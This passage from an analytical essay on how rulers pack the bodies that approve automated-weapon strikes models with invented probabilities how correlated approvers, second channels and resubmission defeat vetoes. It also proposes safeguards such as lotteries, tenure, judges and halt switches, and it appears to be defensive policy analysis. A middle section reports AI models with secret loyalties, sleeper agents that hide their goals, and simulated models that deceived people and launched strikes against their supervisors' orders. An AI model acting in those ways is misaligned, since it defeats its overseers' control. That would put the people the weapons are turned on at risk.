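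Packing can remove every likely refusal from the approval body, which no ruler has managed with an army. It is more complete in that sense, but engineers and suppliers may still refuse, whoever the approvers are.

### Why keep the seats at all?

A ruler who can fill every approval seat with relatives could presumably abolish the seats, which would save 300 salaries and remove the risk that an approver might hold out for favours. He may still have reasons to keep them.

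One is legality, since officials, soldiers and foreign banks often go on cooperating with a government as long as its orders have the right signatures. In the interview, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power. He describes leaders who undermine the independence of the courts and legislature by packing them with loyalists, and gives Venezuela as the clearest example of a democracy that ended this way. These leaders found packed institutions more useful than closed ones, which is the closest thing to direct evidence that a ruler would pack an approval body and keep it. But courts do much besides restrain the ruler, so he has more reason to keep a court than a panel that only approves strikes.

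Appearance matters for similar reasons. After a massacre, a ruler can tell foreign governments that a defence minister, a general and a judge reviewed the attack. That could be enough for an ally looking for an excuse to keep selling him parts. Their review also spreads the blame if the attack goes badly.

Approval can make the approvers guilty too. Historians report that Saddam made surviving party leaders join the firing squads during his purge of July 1979. Someone who has taken part in killings has more to fear from the next government, so he has more reason to defend the current one. A signed approval would have a similar effect and would be easier for a court to use as evidence. Shared guilt does not always secure loyalty, however. Many of the Syrian soldiers who went home in 2024 belonged to units notorious for repression.

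The ruler may also want protection against error. A hacker could forge an order, or a faulty system could mistake the ruler's own convoy for a rebel column. An approver who signs everything would catch neither problem. Obedient approvers are enough if the ruler wants only legality, appearance or shared guilt, but to catch mistakes he needs someone able and willing to refuse.

A ruler who packs the approval seats would like approvers who reject mistaken targets and accept cruel ones. Such people exist, but it is hard to check for mistakes without also learning which targets are cruel. An approver who checks whether a reported armed gang is really one will sometimes find people queuing outside a bakery, and must then decide whether that counts as a mistake.

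### When AI could replace the loyalists

Packing approval seats with loyalists may be temporary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators now rely on other people to keep them in power, and argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this constraint. AI would replace soldiers and civil servants first. A ruler who had seized power with human supporters could later replace them too, including his closest allies, with AI systems that obey only him. He would then no longer need to reward relatives for their loyalty, and no approver could withhold consent to get a larger reward.

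They consider AI that outperforms top human experts in skills such as strategic planning and cyber attack, and states that have put such systems in charge of weapons. They don't expect the systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because people will press for military AI to follow the law and ethical norms. But they worry that this pressure will weaken in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to give them orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders. Davidson adds in the interview that, under current American law, it might be legal to program robots to obey the commander-in-chief.

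*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the idea that rulers could rely on machines in this way, and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Strong states depend on virtues such as loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which AI agents can only simulate. A ruler can't punish the agents in any way that matters to them, and they may develop in ways nobody intended.

The point about virtue is weaker than it sounds, because a ruler only needs a drone to fire when he gives the order and at no other time. A simulation of loyalty that achieved this would be enough. The point about unpredictability is more serious, and some evidence supports it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models played military and political decision-makers. In a 2024 study, all five models tested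 tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that they could deceive people without being told to and could launch nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

These were simulations with models that are now old, so they can't show how often a current system would disobey. They also give little reason to expect that an automated force would spare protesters. A model that launches a strike against orders is unreliable, but it has not shown the reluctance that makes soldiers hold their fire. A ruler who read such results might decide to keep human approvers after all, to stop the system from firing against orders.

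The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is evidence of the other kind of disobedience. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeals court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The article is an opinion column that contradicts itself about which judge wrote the majority opinion, so its details should be treated with caution. The Associated Press report confirms the main point. The judges noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and they found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that the company might use the model's design to block tasks the military considered authorized.

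This shows that a military can't assume an AI system bought from someone else will obey it. But those refusals came from the developer's choices, and a ruler with his own developers could have them choose differently.

The ruler would then depend on the developers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that whoever builds an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, so that it passes every test and later acts for someone other than its apparent master. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. According to the Forethought report, such deception is still basic and easy to detect but could become much harder to find as AI improves. The report also advises governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. A ruler who did the same would be using a form of counterbalancing, with software companies in place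 of guard units.

Whether AI will replace packed approvers is therefore unknown. It depends on whether a ruler comes to trust a machine more than his relatives, whom he has far more experience of judging. Saddam could ask a young officer's uncles about his character, but he would have had to ask the engineers who trained an AI system what it would do in a coup.

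## Measuring and protecting independent refusals

A law that requires twelve signatures before a drone launch may be no safer than one that requires two if few of the twelve make up their own minds. A refusal is independent if it does not depend on what the other approvers do or on a loyalty they share. A large approval body may contain very few people who would refuse independently.

### Twelve seats and one opinion

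A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Twelve people sit on an approval body, and any one of them can block an order. The ruler submits an unlawful order. Each approver refuses with probability 0.2, whatever the others do. The order passes only if all twelve approve, so the chance of a block is

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93.

Each member would approve four unlawful orders in five, yet together they stop nearly all of them.

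Now suppose that the twelve belong to one circle. With probability 0.9 they decide as one, because a senior member makes up his mind, with the same 0.2 chance of refusing, and the rest follow him. Otherwise they decide separately. The chance of a block falls to

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.93 ≈ 0.27.

No member of the body has become more willing to approve unlawful orders. If the ruler also appoints loyalists, who refuse with probability 0.02, the chance of a block drops to about 0.04. The table shows the two effects separately.

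| Each member's chance of refusing | Chance of a block if members decide separately | Chance of a block if they decide as one nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 27% |
| 2% | 22% | 4% |

Twelve outsiders who follow one patron are therefore hardly more protection than twelve loyalists who decide separately.

Statisticians have a formula for converting a group like this into an equivalent number of independent people. If r is the correlation between any two members' decisions, n approvers count as about

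n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The correlation is 0 when one member's decision reveals nothing about another's, and 1 when they always agree. In the example it equals 0.9, the probability of deciding as one, so the twelve count as 12 ÷ 10.9, or about 1.1 approvers.

The idea comes from research on combining information. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. The formula's result cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9 a thousand people would count as about 1.1 independent people. Even at a modest correlation of 0.3, twelve people count as 2.8.

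The effective number is only a rough guide to the chance of a block, because the formula measures how accurate an average is. In the example, about 1.4 independent approvers would give the same 27% chance of a block. There also seems to be no estimate of r for any real approval body.

Shared loyalty is only one reason approvers might decide alike. If they all read the same intelligence file, they can all make the same mistake, and a second source of information could then be more useful than another approver. For example, twelve honest people from twelve provinces may sign an order to attack an armed gang that the ruler's security service has invented.

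Independent vetoes also block some lawful orders. If each of the twelve wrongly refuses a lawful order 2% of the time, the body blocks 22% of lawful orders, which a country under attack would hardly tolerate. Requiring two refusals to block an order reduces this to about 2%, but the body then stops only 73% of unlawful orders instead of 93%. A ruler who wanted to weaken the body could propose this change and reasonably argue that it prevents mistaken refusals.

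### Asking another body, or asking again

A ruler who can't change the members' minds may be able to go around them. A second approval channel is another body that can authorize force when the first has refused. Take a diverse body that approves an unlawful order with probability 0.07 and a packed one that approves it with probability 0.96, and assume that neither influences the other. If either body's consent is enough, the order fails only when both refuse, so it passes with probability

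1 − 0.93 × 0.04 ≈ 0.96.

If both must consent, it passes about 7% of the time (0.07 × 0.96). In the first case the diverse body makes almost no difference, even if its members still meet and vote honestly. The chief of Saddam Hussein's general staff later claimed that the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. If so, the general staff was in a similar position.

The ruler can also dismiss the people who refused and submit the order again. With twelve independent approvers, between two and three refuse on average. Suppose that he replaces them with strangers who are just as likely to refuse, and that everyone who approved the order once will approve it again. A seat then blocks the second vote only if its first holder and the replacement both refuse, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After k submissions, the chance that the order has passed is

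(1 − 0.2ᵏ)¹².

| Number of submissions | Chance that the order has passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 91% |

By the third vote, the ruler has dismissed about three people on average, without having to find any loyalists. If he appoints loyalists who refuse only 2% of the time, the order has a 95% chance of passing by the second vote. The calculation leaves out how the other members react to the dismissals, which may make some too frightened to refuse and others angry enough to change their votes.

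### Burundi: parity in the army, loyalists in the police

One obvious remedy is to require an approval body to include people from different communities. Burundi applied such a rule to its whole army after the civil war that followed President Melchior Ndadaye's murder. The Arusha Agreement of 2000 called for ethnic parity in the security forces. A 2004 law then barred any ethnic group from making up more than half of either the commanders or the ordinary soldiers, according to International Crisis Group's *Burundi* (2017). A separate deal gave the main rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, 40% of command posts. The new army combined the mostly Tutsi soldiers of the old army with the mostly Hutu rebels they had been fighting.

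In *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?*, Samii (2013) treated this army as a hard case for testing two opposing views. Social psychologists suggest that serving together can reduce prejudice, while many political scientists have argued that rules requiring groups to mix may harden the divisions between them. Samii's results favoured the first view. But a soldier can lose his prejudice against Hutu or Tutsi comrades and still obey every order the president gives.

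That obedience came into question in April 2015, when President Pierre Nkurunziza of the CNDD-FDD announced that he would run for a third term and large protests followed. The army stayed out of the repression, and some soldiers stepped between demonstrators and the police. One would hope to see this restraint from a mixed force. But it isn't clear that the president ever ordered the army to clear the streets, so its neutrality may not have been a refusal.

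He had less need of the army because he had the police and the intelligence service. The government had not implemented the agreed quotas in the police or applied them strictly in the intelligence service, and it had placed its civil war allies in both. The police cracked down violently. Wilen, Birantamije and Ambrosetti (2017) suggest that the loyalty of these two forces may even have allowed the army to become less political, since the regime no longer depended on it. In the model's terms, Burundi had a diverse force and a packed one, and either could act without the other.

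The army was less united than its quotas made it look. Former rebels kept their own network, which connected them to the presidency through General Adolphe Nshimirimana, a former intelligence chief. Members of the network could expect promotion whatever their official superiors thought of them. They avoided the officers' mess in the capital and met in Nshimirimana's bars.

Some officers who had fought on opposite sides had nevertheless learned to trust one another. On 13 May 2015 a former armed forces chief from the ruling party and a former defence minister from the old army led a failed coup. According to International Crisis Group, years of integration could explain such alliances. Members of a mixed approval body might likewise come to trust one another enough to resist a ruler, who would then have reason to worry that they might also be plotting against him.

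By custom, the defence minister and the chief of staff came from opposite sides of the civil war. After the coup attempt, the government kept the ethnic balance in senior appointments, but the new defence minister, a Tutsi, was a civilian from the president's party. Wilen and colleagues report that soldiers of the old army saw his appointment as a political takeover. International Crisis Group cites a soldier's view that loyal Tutsi appointees were merely "bit players".

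The balance then eroded. The government changed the quota for new recruits to 60% Hutu and 40% Tutsi from 2016, and forced 300 soldiers, most of them Tutsi, to retire at the end of 2016. Assassins killed officers on both sides, and Burundian military sources estimate that between 600 and 2,000 soldiers deserted. In December 2015, after rebels attacked three military bases, the security forces carried out summary killings in opposition districts of the capital. Wilen and colleagues think the army probably took part.

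Parity lasted for about a decade, while the political bargain behind it held. When the president wanted control, he could find people of the required origin who would obey him.

### Lebanon: refusal by community

Lebanon's army has a longer record of refusals. The best-known came in 1958, when President Camille Chamoun, a Maronite Christian, asked the army to intervene against his opponents and its commander, Fouad Chehab, also a Maronite, refused. Chehab became president later that year. According to Arab Reform Initiative's *Lebanon’s Army in Limbo*, army commanders have since avoided taking sides in internal disputes, which often makes them compromise candidates for the presidency. An approver is in a much stronger position to refuse if he thinks refusing will help his career than if he expects to lose his job for it.

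Maronites had traditionally dominated the army as a whole. The CIA's *Lebanese Army Fact Sheet* (2007), a declassified document from the civil war years, describes attempts from 1977 onwards to make the balance more equal as only partly successful. The army had already split in January 1976, when a young Sunni officer led a breakaway that about 3,000 soldiers joined.

Later refusals also followed community lines. In September 1983 Druze soldiers deserted when their brigade fought Druze militias. The following February the army command ordered its forces to bomb parts of Beirut held by Amal, a Shia militia. Amal's leader, Nabih Berri, called on Shia soldiers to disobey and join him, and many did.

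These soldiers' refusals hampered the army, but those who acted on Berri's call did not refuse independently. If he had told them to fire, many might have done so. A mixed approval body could contain similar blocs, each following an outside leader.

Suppose that the twelve approvers form three blocs of four, one from each of three communities, and that each bloc votes as one with a 0.2 chance of refusing. The chance of a block is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If a bloc refuses 80% of the time when its own people are the target, the chance rises to

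1 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.87.

A fourth community with no seats gets only the 49%. Mixed membership therefore protects a community best when some member of the body would particularly mind its people being killed, and the body's designers have to guess in advance which communities will need protection.

After the war ended in 1990, the army dissolved its sectarian units and mixed their members. Arab Reform Initiative expects that this will probably make future defections less damaging to the army. Carnegie Endowment (2016) found that since 1990 officers have formed groups as much around politics, generation and professional identity as around sect. A count of Christians and Muslims would therefore miss many of the connections that might lead officers to make the same decision.

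Choosing cadets for religious balance can lose an army talent, much as choosing for loyalty does, though it leaves the ruler with less control over who gets in. Each year some 2,000 to 3,000 Muslims apply to the military academy, but only about 300 Christians do. If the academy admitted equal numbers of each, a Christian applicant would be seven to ten times as likely to get in as a Muslim.

Mixing can also slow decisions. In August 2025 the Lebanese government decided to restore its monopoly on arms, which mainly meant disarming Hezbollah, and told the army to plan for it. The commander, General Rodolphe Haykal, proceeded cautiously because the command feared that Shia officers and soldiers would disobey and the army would break up again. The army's five-stage plan relied on negotiation. In March 2026 a newspaper published a statement from anonymous "Patriotic Officers" who objected to any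 confrontation, though it is unclear whether serving officers wrote it. The Arab Reform Initiative considers the commander's concern for unity legitimate but argues that indefinite caution has serious drawbacks.

The government had lawful authority to give the order. People who value Chehab's refusal in 1958 may not welcome the same reluctance when an elected cabinet wants to disarm a militia. An approval body would at least avoid the danger that worries Haykal most, since twelve officials who disagree can't take tanks and form a rival army.

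### Signs an outsider could check

The stacked-army datasets by Johnson and Thurber and by Harkness could serve as models for a record of who sits on an approval body. The record would have an entry for each seat in each year and would list deputies separately, because a deputy may be on duty when the body has to decide.

Four signs seem most worth recording.

| Sign | What to record | Possible innocent explanation |
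|---|---|---|
| Shared origin | Kinship, home district, sect, party and earlier service together | The country or profession is small |
| Common appointer | Who appoints, promotes and can dismiss each member | The constitution gives one office all defence appointments |
| Removals after refusals | Dates of refusals and departures | Members retired or finished their terms |
| New bodies with overlapping powers | Laws, budgets and orders that let someone else authorize the same force | The state needs faster decisions or specialist knowledge |

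Shared origin with the president is probably the easiest tie to discover, but Chehab and Burundi's defence minister show that it can be very misleading. How easily an approver can be dismissed is more informative. An approver from the president's village who has a secure job may be freer to refuse than a stranger who can be dismissed at any time.

Even a few removals can be evidence that refusing an order makes approvers more likely to lose their posts. Suppose that approvers normally have a 10% chance of leaving in any year, and that six have refused an order. If refusals have no effect on departures, the chance that three or more of the six leave within a year is only 1.6%, and the chance that five or more leave is about 1 in 18,000. An outsider would need only the dates of refusals and departures to check this, and a government could release those dates without revealing the targets.

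Removals reveal packing only while it is under way. Once the ruler has filled the seats with people who never refuse, he has nobody left to punish and the removals stop. If a body approves every order, its members may be obedient, or commanders may have stopped submitting orders they expect it to reject. Frequent agreement among members is also ambiguous, because independent people will agree when a case is clear. Votes on doubtful orders would reveal more, if an outsider could identify those orders.

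One useful way to detect a second channel of authorization is to compare attacks with approvals. If hospitals and journalists count forty separate strikes in a month and the approval body decided only twenty-five requests, either some requests covered several strikes or someone else authorized the rest. Both possibilities deserve investigation. Burundi's repression came to depend on special units with short chains of command alongside the official hierarchy, and an observer watching only the general staff would have missed them.

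Adding the four signs into one score would be a mistake. A perfectly mixed body with secure members would score well on three of them but still be nearly useless if the ruler could get the same order approved elsewhere.

Secrecy limits all of this. Burundi published its senior military appointments in November 2015, so outsiders could see that the appointments respected ethnic parity. Its parliament then spent several months examining the army's composition but had announced no conclusions by April 2017. A state that wanted to reassure its citizens would have to let someone outside the government inspect the approval records.

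### More signatures, and a judge

In their report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend arrangements that involve either a chain of officials or a group of senior ones. Both increase the number of people who must cooperate, but they might not add many independent refusals. In a chain, a colonel's next promotion often depends on the general who passed him the order. Senior officials may be equals and still owe their jobs to the same head of state.

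The judicial veto that the report suggests adding may therefore be the most valuable part of the proposal, since in many countries a minister cannot promote or dismiss judges. In the model, adding one independent judge who has a 20% chance of refusing raises the packed body's chance of a block from 4% to 23%. Adding twelve more loyalists would raise it only to about 6%. The benefit disappears if the ruler has packed the courts too.

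The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. One is that a leader can't remove all of them alone. For example, a government can't change the terms of service for an AI system it buys on its own. That reason has weakened in the United States since the June 2026 memorandum against letting suppliers block military AI.

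Another reason is that many people might try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This makes the safeguards more promising against a sudden grab for power than against a ruler who spends ten years filling seats. The report's analysis of safeguards is also specific to democracies. In a state like Saddam's, nobody outside the ruler's circle could have imposed these rules on him.

### Choosing approvers by lot

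Random assignment makes it harder to know which approvers need to be loyal. In the invented state with 300 approvers on twenty bodies, a plotter could gain control of a tenth of the automated force by winning over the thirty people on two of those bodies. If a lottery instead drew three approvers from the full roster for each order, those thirty people would fill all three seats only about once in 1,100 orders. A ruler with 150 loyalists on the roster would get an entirely loyal panel 12% of the time and would need about 290 to get one 90% of the time.

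These figures describe how often a panel consists entirely of loyalists. The chance that a panel approves an unlawful order is higher, because outsiders may approve it too, and a panel of three has fewer members who might refuse than a panel of twelve.

A lottery also makes it more tempting to resubmit a refused order. A ruler with 150 loyalists has a 73% chance of drawing at least one wholly loyal panel in ten attempts. Random assignment therefore needs a rule that a refusal is final unless the facts have changed, and someone independent must judge whether they have. Otherwise the ruler's staff can move the target by a street and present it as a new order. The lottery also needs protection from the people who run it. For example, several institutions could each supply part of the random number.

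### Approvers who can't be dismissed

Secure tenure addresses the dismissals that made resubmission so effective. Approvers could serve long, non-renewable terms, with removal only by a court or legislature and only for misconduct. A replacement should have no vote on an order that their predecessor refused.

Staggered terms would slow packing further. Suppose that twelve independent members serve twelve-year terms, with one seat becoming vacant each year, and that any member can veto an order. Each has a 20% chance of refusing an unlawful order, but the ruler fills every vacancy with someone who never refuses. After five years, the seven remaining independent members would still block 79% of unlawful orders. After ten years, the remaining two would block 36%. If a majority could approve an order, the ruler would have the votes he needed after seven years, instead of having to wait twelve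 years for the last independent member to leave.

Tenure also protects approvers who deserve to lose their jobs. One may be taking money from a foreign government, and another may be holding out for favours because he knows nobody can replace him quickly. Suspending such a member while a court hears the case would help only if the suspension couldn't be used to get an order approved. The simplest rule is to count a suspended member as refusing the orders already before the body, but that would let a corrupt approver go on blocking them.

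Legal tenure does not protect anyone from murder or threats. It would not have reassured the Burundian officers on missions abroad who feared returning home. Approvers might be safer if the record showed that the body had refused but not who had voted no. But secret votes would make it harder for an outsider to notice when those who refused started losing their posts.

### Making a refusal stop the weapon

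All these rules work only if a refusal keeps the drones on the ground. In De Bruin's coup cases, the threat of resistance mattered more than coordination problems, which suggests that a refusal will have more effect if somebody is able and willing to act on it. An approver might hold a cryptographic key that the weapons need to start, or control a switch that stops them once they are running.

The choice between a key and a halt switch matters most when the approvers are missing. If the ruler arrests them all, weapons that need their keys stay grounded, provided he can't force them to hand the keys over, while weapons that run until someone halts them keep flying. But if a foreign enemy kills the approvers, a system that depends on their keys leaves the country undefended. No design removes both dangers, and a ruler can use the danger of foreign attack to argue for the halt switch.

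Plotters could also use a halt switch to disable the drones that defend the palace. Splitting control of it among several people reduces that risk but makes it slower to use in an accident. Engineers could limit its effect by region or type of weapon, so that the person who stops an attack on a crowd can't also switch off the capital's air defences.

People also have to know about an order before they can stop it. Forethought recommends that developers configure AI systems to alert independent parties when a user asks for help with a coup. Approvers could receive a similar alert when commanders try to launch a weapon without their approval. The people who control the software could disable this alert, so it would need the same protection as the locks.

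### Speed and secrecy

A large and independent body takes time to assemble. If each of twelve approvers can be reached within ten minutes 95% of the time, all twelve can be reached only 54% of the time. Giving each approver a deputy who is just as easy to reach raises this to 97%. But if all twenty-four people know about the operation in advance and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 21%, compared with 11% for the original twelve. Coup plotters also increase the risk of a leak when they recruit more officers.

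Mixed membership may increase the risk of a leak, because the person most likely to object to an attack on a community often has relatives there, and so also has the strongest reason to warn them. A government can reduce this risk by briefing approvers late, but that gives them less time to question the file.

Governments are likely to respond with an emergency procedure that lets a smaller group act when time is short. The American directive on autonomous weapons already allows an exception to its review of new systems in urgent cases. Applied to individual attacks, such a procedure would create a second way to get approval, and a ruler could use it by packing only the smaller group with loyalists.

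The exception could be narrower. Automatic defences could shoot down incoming missiles without anyone's consent, while any force against people inside the country would need the full body's approval. Few domestic operations can't wait half an hour. The emergency order could also expire within hours unless the full body confirmed it, though this wouldn't stop an attack that finished before the order expired.
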